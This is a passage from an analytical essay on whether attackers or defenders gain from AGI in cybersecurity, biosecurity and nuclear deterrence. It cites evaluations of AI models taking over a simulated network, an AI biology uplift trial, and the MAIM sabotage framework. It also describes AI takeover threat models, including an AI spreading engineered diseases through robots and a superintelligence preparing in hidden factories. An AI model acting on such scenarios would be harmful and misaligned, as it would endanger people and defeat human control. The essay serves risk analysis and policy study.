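The other danger is that publishing a flaw tells attackers about it. Relative to the large firms outside China, the number of public programs showing how to exploit the Glasswing firms' flaws rose roughly in line with the number of flaws. The new flaws also scored about the same as the old ones on a standard measure of how likely a flaw is to be attacked. Yet attacks didn't increase, and Mosk suggests this is because attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable targets.

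This is reassuring about the criminals and spies of 2026, but less so about AGIs. An attacker running thousands of copies of an AI would have much more capacity than today's attackers and might exploit flaws they ignore, so the same list of published flaws could lead to many more attacks.

### Cheap attacks and simulated networks

Staff at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, are more worried about offense. In *A Mythos moment?*, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) argue that because of the many-to-one problem, a tool that makes it easier to find a way in can help attackers even if both sides adopt it equally fast. Attacks also suit AI because they proceed in steps, and the computer's response shows at once whether each step worked. They add that defenders can use the same feedback to anticipate and detect intrusions.

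A full attack uses an estimated 100 million tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. That would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much on other leading models, and $50 to $100 on some cheap ones.

These are prices per attempt, and a cheap model may fail almost every time. If a model that costs $100 per attempt succeeded once in 100 attempts, each success would cost $10,000, or $100,000 if it succeeded once in 1,000. The best available estimate of Mythos's success rate comes from AISI, the British institute that also measured how far open-weight models lag. AISI built a simulated company network in which a complete takeover takes 32 steps. A human professional would need about 20 hours, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. At the BIS prices, each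 takeover would cost roughly $17,000 to $33,000.

On average, Mythos completed 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from two months earlier. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later in April, also took over the whole network in some attempts. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of a separate set of expert-level hacking exercises and Mythos solved 68.6%, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. Mosk cites other tests on which Mythos was clearly ahead, but by AISI's measures its lead over the next company lasted only about two weeks. OpenAI restricts dangerous uses of the public version of GPT-5.5.

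The simulated network had no active defenders, which matters a lot in an attack with so many steps. If defenders had an independent 5% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each step, the chance of getting through all 32 would be 0.95³², or about 19%, and a 30% success rate would fall to about 6%. But a real attacker might be more careful than one in a test, or try again somewhere else. And AI agents did break into a real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

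Financial regulators expect attackers to benefit from AI first. *When machines attack* (2026), a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, argues that AI reduces the expertise, time and money that a sophisticated attack requires. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, raised its rating of cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. It expects AI to help attackers in the short to medium term, according to A&O Shearman's *ESRB issues warning on systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models* (2026). The board also thinks AI will probably strengthen defenses eventually, according to *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026), a notice from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of searching for flaws has the same order of events, but the board's view is a judgment,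 and it had no measurement of when the change would come.

### The British warnings

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, deals with attacks on all kinds of organizations, so it has a wider view than any study of software companies. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, predicts that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

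In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks. It had to help with 337 of them and judged 80 to be nationally significant, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* (2026). These totals don't show how many attackers used AI, or how many would have succeeded without it.

At large organizations, 88% of incidents began with a flaw in internet-facing software, a deceptive message, a real user's account, or a remote-access service. Better code would do little about deceptive messages or stolen passwords. Even if an organization's software has no known flaws, an employee can let an intruder in by believing a convincing email, and AI can write such emails cheaply.

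Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that AI lets attackers find and use old weaknesses much faster, though it hasn't invented new ways to attack, and that Britain may face an unprecedented rise in incidents, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* (2026). In its news release *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blamed years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving organizations exposed. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered malware before 2028 in a ransomware attack on Britain, locking a victim's files or machines and demanding payment, according to The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years*. In December, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI had changed the risks for every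 organization.

Horne also expects attackers to use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology throughout the country's critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Giving defenders better tools for finding flaws won't remove these, because they have already been found. Some of the equipment in power stations was never meant to connect to the internet, and its owners may have no patch to install.

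The NCSC sees many attacks, so its forecasts are informed judgments, but it is also trying to persuade organizations to spend more on security. Its warnings are good evidence about which organizations have weak defenses, but weaker evidence about how much AI has increased attacks so far.

### Finding, repairing and installing

The Glasswing results and the NCSC's warnings can both be right because they describe different stages of defense. Someone has to find a flaw, the developer has to repair it, and every user has to install the repair. AI has most clearly sped up the first stage. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a university research group, argued soon after the launch that the bottleneck was moving from finding flaws to repairing them.

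Mosk looked for such a bottleneck. He used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which tells developers about flaws found by outside researchers and publishes them once a repair is out. The Glasswing firms were no slower to repair these flaws than before, and his data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The organizations that maintain versions of Linux still typically passed on repairs within a day of a flaw's publication.

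These figures include only flaws that developers have repaired and disclosed. Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them not yet public. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across his 13 firms, and at that rate it would take about 21 months to publish 10,000. The two numbers don't cover exactly the same organizations, but the difference suggests that a large backlog of undisclosed flaws may have formed, which his data can't show.

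He also can't observe whether anyone installed the repairs. Suppose a bank and a hospital use the same software. The bank installs each repair after three days, and the hospital takes 90 because it has few technicians and can't easily switch off its equipment. Attackers can study a repair to learn what was wrong and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. AI helps the developer publish more repairs, helps attackers exploit the flaws these reveal sooner, and reduces the number of flaws that only attackers know about.

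| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs published each month | 10 | 22 |
| Days attackers need to exploit a flaw once its repair is out | 60 | 5 |
| Flaws that only attackers know about | 5 | 2 |
| Flaws attackers could use against the bank at any time | 5 | 2 |
| Flaws attackers could use against the hospital at any time | 15 | About 64 |

Before AI, attackers could use each published flaw against the hospital for 30 days, so ten were open at any time, plus the five secret ones. With AI, they can use each one for 85 days, and 22 new ones are published every month, so about 62 published flaws are open at any time. The same technology that makes the bank safer makes the hospital much less safe. If the hospital could install repairs within five days, it would be as safe as the bank. In practice, attackers use only a small fraction of the flaws open to them, so the hospital wouldn't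 suffer four times as many attacks, but it would have to rely on attackers being too busy or not interested.

In an assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC said there would almost certainly be a digital divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. In its 2026 review, the NCSC warns that the gap is widening, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

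Lohn points out that the defender and the target are often different organizations. A hospital depends on the companies that write its software and perhaps on another company that watches its network. This dependence could narrow the gap, because one capable AI could protect thousands of hospitals if they all let it install repairs automatically. The British government is trying something similar with Cyber Shield, a five-year program to build automated defenses on a national scale. In a trial, it also used AI to search its own code and found hundreds of possible flaws. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the UK AI Security Institute and the NCSC say defenders can use AI to strengthen systems, to detect and investigate threats, and to automate their response. Of these uses, only strengthening systems resembles what Mosk measured.

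As with any shared defense, one bad repair or one break-in could then affect every hospital at once. Another obstacle, Aldasoro and colleagues note, is that whoever finds a flaw in widely shared software often gets only a small part of the benefit. If a bank spends $100,000 to find a flaw that would have cost it $50,000 and all other banks together $5 million, the search is well worth the money for the banks as a group, but that bank loses money on it. They therefore argue for coordinated searches and shared information.

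### From these results to rival AGIs

Glasswing gave defenders an advanced model while most attackers had weaker ones, and AISI gave an advanced model to an attacker on an undefended network. Neither shows what happens when one AGI attacks a network that another AGI of similar ability is defending. Mosk says that once attackers have comparable models, the outcome will depend on which side is more capable. Open-weight models have been only months behind the best closed ones in hacking, so defenders may soon lose the advantage they had in his data.

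Much of the danger to hospitals and utilities also comes from people's delays in making repairs. These delays might matter less to an AGI protecting its own data center, because it could test and install a repair within minutes. But it would still depend on outside electricity, and the local power company might be running old equipment that nobody can repair.

If both sides can find the same software flaws, other abilities may decide the contest. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense research institute, suggests that the advantage would move to work where people can still contribute, such as using insiders or combining hacking with physical action. AGIs might do those things too, by bribing an employee or controlling a robot. Results from searching software for flaws would then be a poor guide to the whole conflict.

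The evidence also concerns theft, extortion and disruption rather than conquest. An AGI that locked a rival's files for a week would do a lot of damage without eliminating the rival. To win permanently, it would have to disable every copy and backup of the rival's system and prevent the owner from retaliating by other means. Stuxnet suggests that precise physical damage can be expensive even when ordinary break-ins are cheap. AI could reduce that expense, since much of it goes to skilled work, but we can't infer by how much from the cost of taking over a simulated office network.

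Glasswing may be most informative as an example of the security dilemma. Anthropic allowed American firms to use Mythos only for defense, but a Chinese official could reasonably worry that the American government would use it, or something like it, against Chinese networks, while Chinese companies couldn't use it to protect themselves. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control, although a private company imposed it. Sharing the repairs would help Chinese companies more than sharing the model would, and would give away less, but it would reveal the flaws in every system that hadn't yet installed them.

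## What AI changes in biological attack and defense

Health workers have to vaccinate billions of people one at a time, while a software patch can reach millions of machines in a day. This is one reason people who expect offense to win among many AGIs often use engineered disease as their example. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that attackers have a strong advantage in biology because pathogens copy themselves. A small release could become a worldwide disaster before anyone had a cure.

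Suppose an attacker infects 100 people with a new disease and the number of cases doubles every five days. If nothing slows it down, there will be about 100 million cases after 100 days. The attacker has nothing more to do after the first day, while the defenders have to notice the disease, work out what it is, and then develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

Covid-19 showed which of these steps take longest. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days. Britain began vaccinating the public that December, but at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. An AI that could design a vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days. To save months, it would have had to speed up trials, manufacturing and distribution.

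### The evidence that attackers have the advantage

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that one study suggests offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The study is *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, which the research organization RAND published in 2025. According to a summary by Stephen Turner, *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), it compares attackers and defenders in five ways and finds that attackers are better off in four:

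- Pathogens spread faster than people can develop and distribute medicines.
- Making a pathogen costs much less than protecting everyone from it.
- An attacker can choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens and countless possible variants, as well as the time and place. Defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- An attacker can fail many times and try again, but a single failure of defense could be catastrophic.

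Defenders have more money, better laboratories and open access to science, and they don't have to work in secret.

The RAND study, which isn't mainly about AI, argues that defenders could lose their one advantage as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes expertise easier to get. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange calls the study the best and most detailed he has seen on the subject. He concludes that developing technology that helps defenders more than attackers is much harder in biology than in other fields.

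By Turner's rough estimate, making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and emergency staff cost billions. If we take $500,000 and $5 billion, the ratio of attack cost to defense cost, R, is one ten-thousandth. At that ratio, an attacker with 1% of the world's resources could easily beat everyone else combined, so the 99-to-1 argument fails.

But $500,000 is the price of one attempt. If only one attempt in 100 succeeded, each success would cost $50 million and R would be one hundredth, about the level at which such an attacker and the rest of the world are evenly matched. The $5 billion would also protect people against natural diseases, so only part of it is a cost of stopping attackers.

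Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had also tried biological weapons and failed, although it had plenty of money and some trained scientists. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a similar group with AI could do far more damage. AI would have helped the cult if it failed for lack of knowledge, but perhaps not if it lacked practical skill.

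### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested how much AI helps people with little practical skill. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together model virus production, using a harmless virus. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off.

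Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain such a small difference.

There were some signs that AI helped. The group with AI had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

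The trial could also have missed a real effect on the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The trial also left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

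The models available to participants included OpenAI's o3. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3 did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. Yet both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A model that answers experts' questions well may be much less useful to someone who doesn't know what to ask or can't tell when the answer is wrong.

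The trial's result is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but much less informative about trained scientists or newer models. An AGI could plan the work itself and direct skilled employees or laboratory robots, which nobody in the trial could do.

### What the developers found

AI companies run their own tests for biological risk, and in 2025 several of them took precautions because of the results. Bengio and colleagues describe three cases:

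- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but couldn't rule out that further testing would find some.
- OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking as having "High" capability, also as a precaution.
- Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

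People in the trial could use Opus 4 from the beginning and GPT-5 for about the last two weeks, so Hong and colleagues tested some of the models that had worried their developers. The trial's results don't contradict the companies' findings, because the companies hadn't shown that their models were dangerous and the trial was too small to show that they were safe. Anthropic had also found that AI without safeguards substantially helped people with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon.

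Each company made these threshold findings about its own model, using a threshold it set itself. A company may want to appear careful or to avoid delaying a product, so outsiders can't easily tell which way its judgment leans. Companies also publish different amounts of detail and sometimes withhold sensitive results. The trial had independent judges who didn't know which participants had used AI, although an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, helped pay for the trial.

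### Defenses that work against many pathogens

An attacker gains less from a choice of 1,500 pathogens if one defense works against most of them. Turner recommends disinfecting air and surfaces and developing rapid tests, and Buterin's defensive program relies on similar measures. Defenders can put most of these in place before they know what the threat is.

| Defense | Why it covers many threats | Main weakness |
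|---|---|---|
| Cleaner indoor air | Filters and ultraviolet light work on most germs in the air | Does little against diseases that spread by touch, water or insects |
| Respirators and other protective equipment | They keep out particles of many kinds | People need them before an outbreak and have to wear them properly |
| Early detection by genetic sequencing | Laboratories can read all the genetic material in a sample without knowing what to look for | Authorities still have to recognize the danger and act |
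| Screening of DNA orders | Suppliers can check every order against a list of dangerous sequences | It depends on what is on the list and on nearly all suppliers taking part |

Screening needs more knowledge of the threat than the other three, but it can stop an attack before it begins.

These defenses can help even if they don't stop an outbreak. In the earlier example, cases doubled every five days and reached 100 million after 100 days. If cleaner air slowed the doubling time to ten days, there would be only about 100,000 cases after 100 days. If cases still doubled every five days, detecting the outbreak 20 days sooner would mean one-sixteenth as many cases when the response began. Either improvement would give vaccine makers more time.

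They may also be cheap compared with the damage they prevent. Suppose a country wants reusable respirators for the ten million workers who keep its food, power, water and hospitals going. At $50 each, they would cost $500 million. Training and spare filters would add to that, but the country wouldn't have to buy a new respirator for each new disease.

Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 AI tools for biology, of which only 3% had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a proposal to let only legitimate scientists use the most dangerous biological data. This restriction could slow useful research and would not protect data that people have already copied.

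Spending on protection is also small. Britain's AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in seed grants for protecting society against AI risks of all kinds, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. Bengio and colleagues add that there is little concrete evidence about how well such measures work against AI-related threats.

AI can improve defenses too. *Biosecurity Really* (Endy, Moront and colleagues, 2025) argues that the technologies that increase biological risks can also provide better surveillance, vaccines, tests and treatments. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) also expects AI to help with detection and crisis response, but warns that it could make weapons more destabilizing. According to *You don't understand the offense defense balance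 pt 1*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, thinks attackers have the advantage in biology but that new technology could conceivably change this.

AI can examine genetic data from thousands of places at once, but it can't install filters in schools. Until robots can do that, defenders will need money and workers before an attack.

### Who would be afraid to start a pandemic

A pathogen that spreads is hard to keep out of the attacker's own country, so a government that started a pandemic could lose millions of its own people even if nobody retaliated. Rival states with AGIs would therefore have a strong reason not to use such a weapon, however cheap it was. A weapon that didn't spread would be safer for the attacker, but it would lose the main advantage biology gives to offense.

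This restraint weakens if a government can protect its own people first. It would have trouble vaccinating 60 million people in secret, but it could openly install air filters and stockpile respirators. If its rivals had neither, they might fear that it was preparing to attack, much as Soviet leaders feared Reagan's missile shield. Sharing the equipment would reduce that fear. It would also make everyone safer, because an outbreak would have fewer places to spread.

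States may hold back from starting a pandemic because it could spread to their own people, but a group that doesn't care whether its own members survive has no such reason for restraint. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis allows for a few people like this. If AGI were available to anyone as an open-weight model, safety would depend on how many of them there were, whether AI could make up for the skills they lacked, and whether defenders could contain an outbreak.

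An AI can't fall ill, but a pandemic would still harm it if it needed the people who died to run its power stations. It has less to lose from a pandemic as robots become able to do more of the work. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that takes over robots, uses them to spread several engineered diseases, and then slowly rebuilds industry under its own control. This would be possible only if enough machines kept running until the robots could maintain them.

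A pandemic also wouldn't directly harm a rival AI, though it could cripple one that relied on human staff. AIs that acted for themselves and didn't depend on people might therefore live in peace with one another even though any of them could kill every human. The offense-defense balance in biology would then hardly affect peace among the AIs, though it would still matter greatly to people.

Good defenses could still discourage an AI that wasn't afraid of disease. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) proposes deterring biological threats to the United States by making the country better able to withstand them. An attacker has less to gain from starting an outbreak if society can withstand it. The attacker only has to care whether the attack works, even if it doesn't fear illness or punishment. An AI that released a disease and failed to disable people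 would also reveal its hostility while they could still shut it down.

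## Whether deterrence can stand in for defense

Nuclear weapons gave attackers an enormous advantage as measured by damage, yet the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider deterrence central to avoiding one. Each superpower expected that if it attacked, the other could still destroy it.

This expectation depended on second-strike capability. A country that keeps some of its missiles on submarines nobody can find doesn't have to fire at the first radar warning, which could be false. Second-strike capability therefore gives a country that can't block an attack much of the safety that Jervis expected from strong defense.

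Deterrence also works against much richer rivals. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States still can't force Russia to give way on what it cares about most, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war. Sam Winter-Levy made this point when he and Nikita Lalwani discussed their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article on AI and nuclear deterrence with 80,000 Hours. If one country used AGI to outgrow everyone else, a nuclear-armed rival left with 1% of world output might still be able to deter an invasion. Fearon makes a similar argument in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. But poorer countries can only do this if AGI doesn't take away their second strike.

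### Whether AGI could remove a second strike

An attacker could try to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before launch, block the orders to launch them, or shoot down the missiles. Winter-Levy and Lalwani discuss how AI might help with each and how the rival could respond.

| What the attacker has to do | How AI might help | How the rival could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Find submarines | Combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes | Jam sensors, play recordings of submarines underwater, stay in well-protected waters near home |
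| Find mobile launchers | Search satellite images and intercepted signals much faster than people can | Cover roads with netting, build decoys, drive faster, attack satellites in a crisis |
| Block launch orders | Break into the networks that detect attacks and carry orders | Use several networks with different software, bury command bunkers, give commanders instructions in advance |
| Stop missiles in flight | Tell warheads from decoys, design cheaper interceptors | Fire more missiles and decoys at once, or deliver bombs by undersea drone |

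Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence by revealing the location of nuclear submarines, pinpointing mobile launchers, or producing a missile defense good enough to prevent retaliation. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could undermine mutual assured destruction. A successful disarming strike could start and end a war between great powers within hours.

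Such warnings are older than the debate about AGI. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, two leading nuclear scholars argued in 2006, and again 17 years later, that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending. No government has attempted a disarming strike in that time. The scholars may have been wrong, or leaders may have been unwilling to bet that the scholars were right.

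The many-to-one problem usually hurts defenders, but here it hurts the attacker. Suppose a country has six submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each submarine and a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, all independent, its chance of destroying everything is only 27%. Even at 99.9% for every weapon, there would be a one-in-ten chance that something survived, and a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. A new sensor that revealed every submarine at once would improve the attacker's odds, because the outcomes would no longer be independent. But if a decoy could fool that sensor, the attacker might miss every submarine.

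As Fearon argues, the attacker also couldn't rehearse. Winter-Levy notes that even testing malware on a rival's nuclear command network might look like the start of a nuclear attack, so the attacker would have to practice on a model of a network it knew little about. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply believe an AI that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Even cutting off a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter that may contain the prime minister's instructions for what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had a system called Dead Hand, designed to retaliate automatically if an attack appeared to have destroyed the national command.

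But an attacker might settle for partial success. Suppose its rival has 300 warheads. The attacker destroys 90% of them before launch, and its missile defenses stop 80% of the remaining 30, so six get through. Destroying warheads before launch also makes the defenses more effective, because they work much better against a few missiles than against hundreds. Most academics think such a victory would be meaningless, since six warheads could kill millions of people. But American policy has long included damage limitation, which rests on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who thinks this way could find an attack tempting well before AGI made a perfect one possible.

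How quickly the other side can respond matters too. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Many countermeasures are simple. Even a country far behind in AI could protect its launchers by putting netting over its roads, but it has to know that it needs to. Rivals would probably notice someone filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile shield, but they might not notice that an AI had become much better at interpreting images its owner already had.

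If AI improves gradually, deterrence among the major nuclear powers will probably survive, because an attacker has to find nearly all of a rival's nuclear forces at once while the rival keeps adapting. A very fast takeoff is harder to judge. Winter-Levy expects governments to need time to test a new capability and change their procedures. Leaders might also choose not to use it, as with the American nuclear monopoly. But an AGI could do much of the testing and planning itself, and its owner might be less willing to hold back than Truman was.

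Deterrence could also survive but become more dangerous. To protect their weapons, governments might drive launchers faster, communicate with them less, or let lower-ranking officers decide when to fire, all of which make accidents more likely. A government could also start a war because it wrongly believed a rival could disarm it. In the same collection as Fearon's paper, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do, and Miles Brundage warns that a state could feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent.

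### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Rather than wait to see what a superintelligence could do to its submarines, a government might try to stop a rival from building one. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They reason that a rival's attempt at AI dominance threatens everyone else whether it succeeds or fails. If the rival keeps control of its superintelligence, others are at its mercy, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Other states will therefore sabotage the project, and a government that expects this has less reason to start. They describe five levels of response:

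1. Spying on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secret sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Attacks on many data centers at once, or threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The threat to sabotage a rival's dangerous AI project is in one way more believable than the threat of nuclear retaliation, because sabotage removes the danger, while a government gains little by retaliating after its own cities have been destroyed. But for the same reason, a government might sabotage the project without waiting to see whether the threat works. The sabotage also doesn't have to end the project permanently, since a long delay may be enough.

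MAIM depends on data centers being easy to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses, and recommend similar understandings not to fortify data centers. They think burying a huge data center would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still reach it, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Better computer security would weaken this kind of deterrence, which is the downside Carlsmith noted.

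### Objections to MAIM

A government can't threaten a project it doesn't know about, or one it can't tell from ordinary business. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so closely integrated that monitoring would expose states' military and economic secrets. Suppose a rival has 20 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for dominance. Spies have a 90% chance of recognizing it, but they wrongly suspect 10% of the others. On average, they will suspect 1.9 harmless projects and 0.9 dangerous ones, so if the government sabotaged every project they suspected, about two thirds of the sabotage would hit harmless projects.

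Hendrycks and colleagues hope to reduce such errors with inspections, which governments might accept for fear of sabotage. An AI could examine code inside a data center and report only whether anyone there was creating a dangerous new model. Hendrycks and colleagues call this idea speculative. It would be especially hard to carry out between rivals who suspected each other of tampering with the inspecting AI.

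It is also hard to say what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues are especially worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research entirely by themselves. Their example has 10,000 copies of an AI, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. But automation may be gradual. If AIs do 60% of a company's research this month and 70% next month, there is no obvious moment to act. A state that waits until it is certain could be too late to stop the recursion, but if it acts sooner, it could attack a company that was only doing ordinary product development.

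Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear to one another in advance that they are ready to use sabotage, and how they might escalate. A government would then know what might happen to it, but not exactly which actions would provoke it. Kreps thinks the main danger is this kind of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and that a faster, more open race might reduce it. Brundage fears that racing would lead developers to neglect safety, which makes a faster race a risky way to reduce uncertainty.

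A developer could spread its computing across many places. Suppose a project needs six months of work at ten equal data centers, and a rival finds and destroys eight of them. The other two would need 30 months to finish, so even an incomplete attack would delay the project by two years. But if a better method cut the computing power needed to a tenth, a single surviving data center could finish in six months. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the AI inspectors they propose could also help if AI development comes to need less computing power or becomes less centralized. Inspectors would still need to know where to look, which is why tracking AI chips matters so much to their plan.

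Sabotage could also lead to war. To reduce that risk, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states build up their cyberweapons so they don't need missiles, and put data centers far from cities. They add that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which helps to hide sabotage and limits the diplomatic damage. But a government that blames bad luck will try again. To deter it, the saboteur has to let it know, or at least suspect, that someone will stop the next attempt too, which makes retaliation more likely.

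Mueller points out that threats of punishment work poorly against attackers who can hide their identity. A project's owner could also make its facilities harder to damage, or give rivals less reason to attack by being open and sharing the technology. Under MAIM, better protection could alarm rivals, so sharing looks safer, but a developer that hopes to dominate will not want to share.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope states will use the time to agree on ways to verify what others are doing and then develop more capable AI safely. That is a reasonable aim for a few governments with large data centers, but it offers much less protection once many people can run dangerous systems on ordinary computers.

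### The attacker's dilemma

Threats of punishment might also discourage attacks by owners of existing AGIs. After the IRA bombed Margaret Thatcher's hotel in Brighton in 1984, it said it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always. Computer security experts have made the opposite point about intruders, who have to avoid being noticed at every step, while the defender needs to notice them only once. The security researcher David Bianco calls this the attacker's dilemma.

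Suppose an attacker gains G if nobody detects the attack and loses L if someone does. If q is the chance of detection, the attack doesn't pay when

q > G ÷ (G + L).

If an attacker gains 10 by going undetected and loses 100 if exposed, the attack stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure passes 10 ÷ 110, or about 9%. An attack with ten steps, each with an independent 1% chance of detection, would have a 9.6% chance of exposure overall, just enough to deter it. Defenders who can't be sure of blocking an attack might therefore still prevent it.

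Deterrence depends on punishing attackers as well as detecting them. Suppose defenders have a 30% chance of noticing an attack, a 50% chance of then working out who was responsible, and a 50% chance of being willing to punish them. The chance of punishment is only 7.5%, which is too low to deter the attacker. The chance needed also rises with the value of winning. If victory is worth 1,000 instead of 10, the chance of punishment has to be 91%. A threat that deters AGI owners from stealing one another's secrets may therefore fail to deter one of them from trying to rule the world.

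Large attacks tend to be easier to notice, partly because more people know about them and might talk. This is somewhat reassuring when governments and companies control the AGIs, but an AI that can do all the work itself has no human accomplices who might expose it.

Herd accepts that this reasoning could help at the AGI stage but thinks it fails once someone has a superintelligence. The reasoning assumes that the victims survive and can punish the attacker. If a superintelligence prepares in hidden factories and then wins, nobody can punish it.

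If his objection is right, only discovery before the attack is complete leads to punishment. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will discover the attack, but only a 5% chance that they will do so before it is complete. The attacker then gains 10 in 95% of cases and loses 100 in 5%. The average gain is 4.5, so attacking is still worthwhile despite the 50% chance of discovery.

Deterrence also depends on how long an attack takes to prepare. If defenders have a 0.2% chance of discovering the preparations each day, an attack that takes 60 days to prepare has an 11% chance of early discovery, which is enough to deter it. An attack that takes ten days has only a 2% chance. A faster AI could therefore make deterrence fail without getting better at hiding. Defenders could compensate by watching the slow parts of an attack, such as building factories or collecting chips.

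Herd's objection only partly applies to a second strike, because a submarine can retaliate after its country has lost. A superintelligence would have to disable the submarines too, or not care about the retaliation. A government would care because it has cities to lose, but an AI with copies in many countries or off the planet might not. As with pandemics, it may have much less to fear if it no longer needs people. Retaliating against cities would then mainly punish the people who live there. Nuclear deterrence is therefore a better substitute for defense between governments than between AIs that act for themselves.

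Herd thinks deterrence might last longer if the AGIs agreed to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence and helped people enforce the agreement. MAIM has a similar aim. Both depend on discovering an attempt early enough to stop it.

### The US-China channel

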